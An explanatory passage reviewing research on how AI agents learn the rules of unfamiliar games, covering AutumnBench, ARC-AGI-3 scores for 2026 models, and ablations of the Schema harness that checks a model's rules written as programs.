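The agent won all its games at the simplest stage. It won 96.6% at a harder stage that used new wording and put familiar characters in new combinations, but kept the movement pattern from training, in which one character chases, one flees and one stands still. When the movement pattern changed, for example to three chasers, it won 51.6%. CRL, a method without a world model that counteracts false links between characters and roles, won 76%, and EMMA, another method without a world model, won 95% after training on easier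 versions. In a separate version of the game with more varied movements in training, LED-WM scored higher than another world model that needed expert demonstrations.

Nguyen and Lee also let the policy practise in imagined versions of each new game before playing it. Its average score rose from 1.448 to 1.451 at one stage and from −0.11 to −0.01 at another, where results varied by about 0.1 between training runs. Reading the manual therefore helped mainly when the description recombined familiar ideas in a familiar kind of game. Similarly, telling a robot that a door slides helps only if the robot has learned what sliding means for its own movements.

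### People and machines in unfamiliar games

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and AI systems learn by experiment. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds. A player first explores a world with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time to repeat an experiment. The player must then fill in hidden parts of a final frame, report when the world's rules have changed, or reach a target arrangement. With doors, these tasks would be working out whether a covered door is open, noticing that somebody has reversed the hinges, and getting to a particular room.

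The 517 human participants did substantially better than five frontier models from 2025. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explored and revised their beliefs. The gap is weak evidence about current models, because results on a similar test have changed quickly.

That test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of colours, and the player has up to seven actions, no instructions and no stated goal. The *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) paper scores each completed level by comparing the player's number of actions, a, with a baseline h from people who played it for the first time:

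level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on that level. Scores for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

When the benchmark came out, every frontier system scored below 1%, as R&D World reported. The later scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date (2026) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 |
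| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100 |

The strongest models now match or beat the human baseline, while smaller models released around the same time still score near zero. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill.

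Astra's score depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes described each game as a compact set of objects, coordinates and rules in its own shorthand.

### Trials, rules and plans

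*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which stage of learning a new game goes wrong. Its harness has a language model write its understanding of a game as a program. The harness replays every recorded action through the program and reports mismatches, uses the program to search for plans, and stops a plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema.

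They also removed one part of the harness at a time. This test used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most actions:

| Version of the harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No replay against past records | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4 |

In one level, the version without search found the rule but used it inefficiently. Its program passed all 252 checks against past transitions, yet it took 233 actions where the complete system took 65. In another level, the version that didn't stop after failed predictions assumed that refuelling stations could be used repeatedly. It continued for 42 actions after the first result that contradicted this, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of that version's actions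 came after a prediction had failed within the same plan.

Revising a program can also remove a correct rule. In a game about mirrors, the version without replay changed its program to fit the current level, and the program then reproduced 65.2% of all past transitions, down from 97.7%.

For strong language models, then, much of the difficulty was in keeping, checking and using the rules they formed. Other systems fail earlier. OneLife's explorer often doesn't reach the situations that would reveal a rule, while the network in MechanismGrid probably had records of the gate and still predicted movement through it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning on ARC-AGI-3. If so, the difficulty there starts even earlier, in working out what the objects are.

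Choosing informative trials is harder to measure separately. DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, comes fairly close because players lose lives for wrong answers. In one game, the player asks whether strings of its choice satisfy an unknown rule and then has to classify new ones. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of 21 games and lost 96 lives without Schema. With Schema, it won 19 games and lost 34 lives. At maximum effort, it won 19 games without Schema and all 21 with it. Both the choice of questions and the reasoning about the answers affect these results, so they can't show which improved.

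Schema accepts a program only if it reproduces every recorded transition. This works because ARC-AGI-3's rules involve no chance, so a single mismatch proves the program wrong. The door robot would not have this advantage, because a door that sticks one time in ten would contradict the correct rule about 20 times in 200 trials. OneLife's weighted laws allow for such chance failures, but OneLife has been tested only with the complete state supplied as text, and its explorer remains its weak point.
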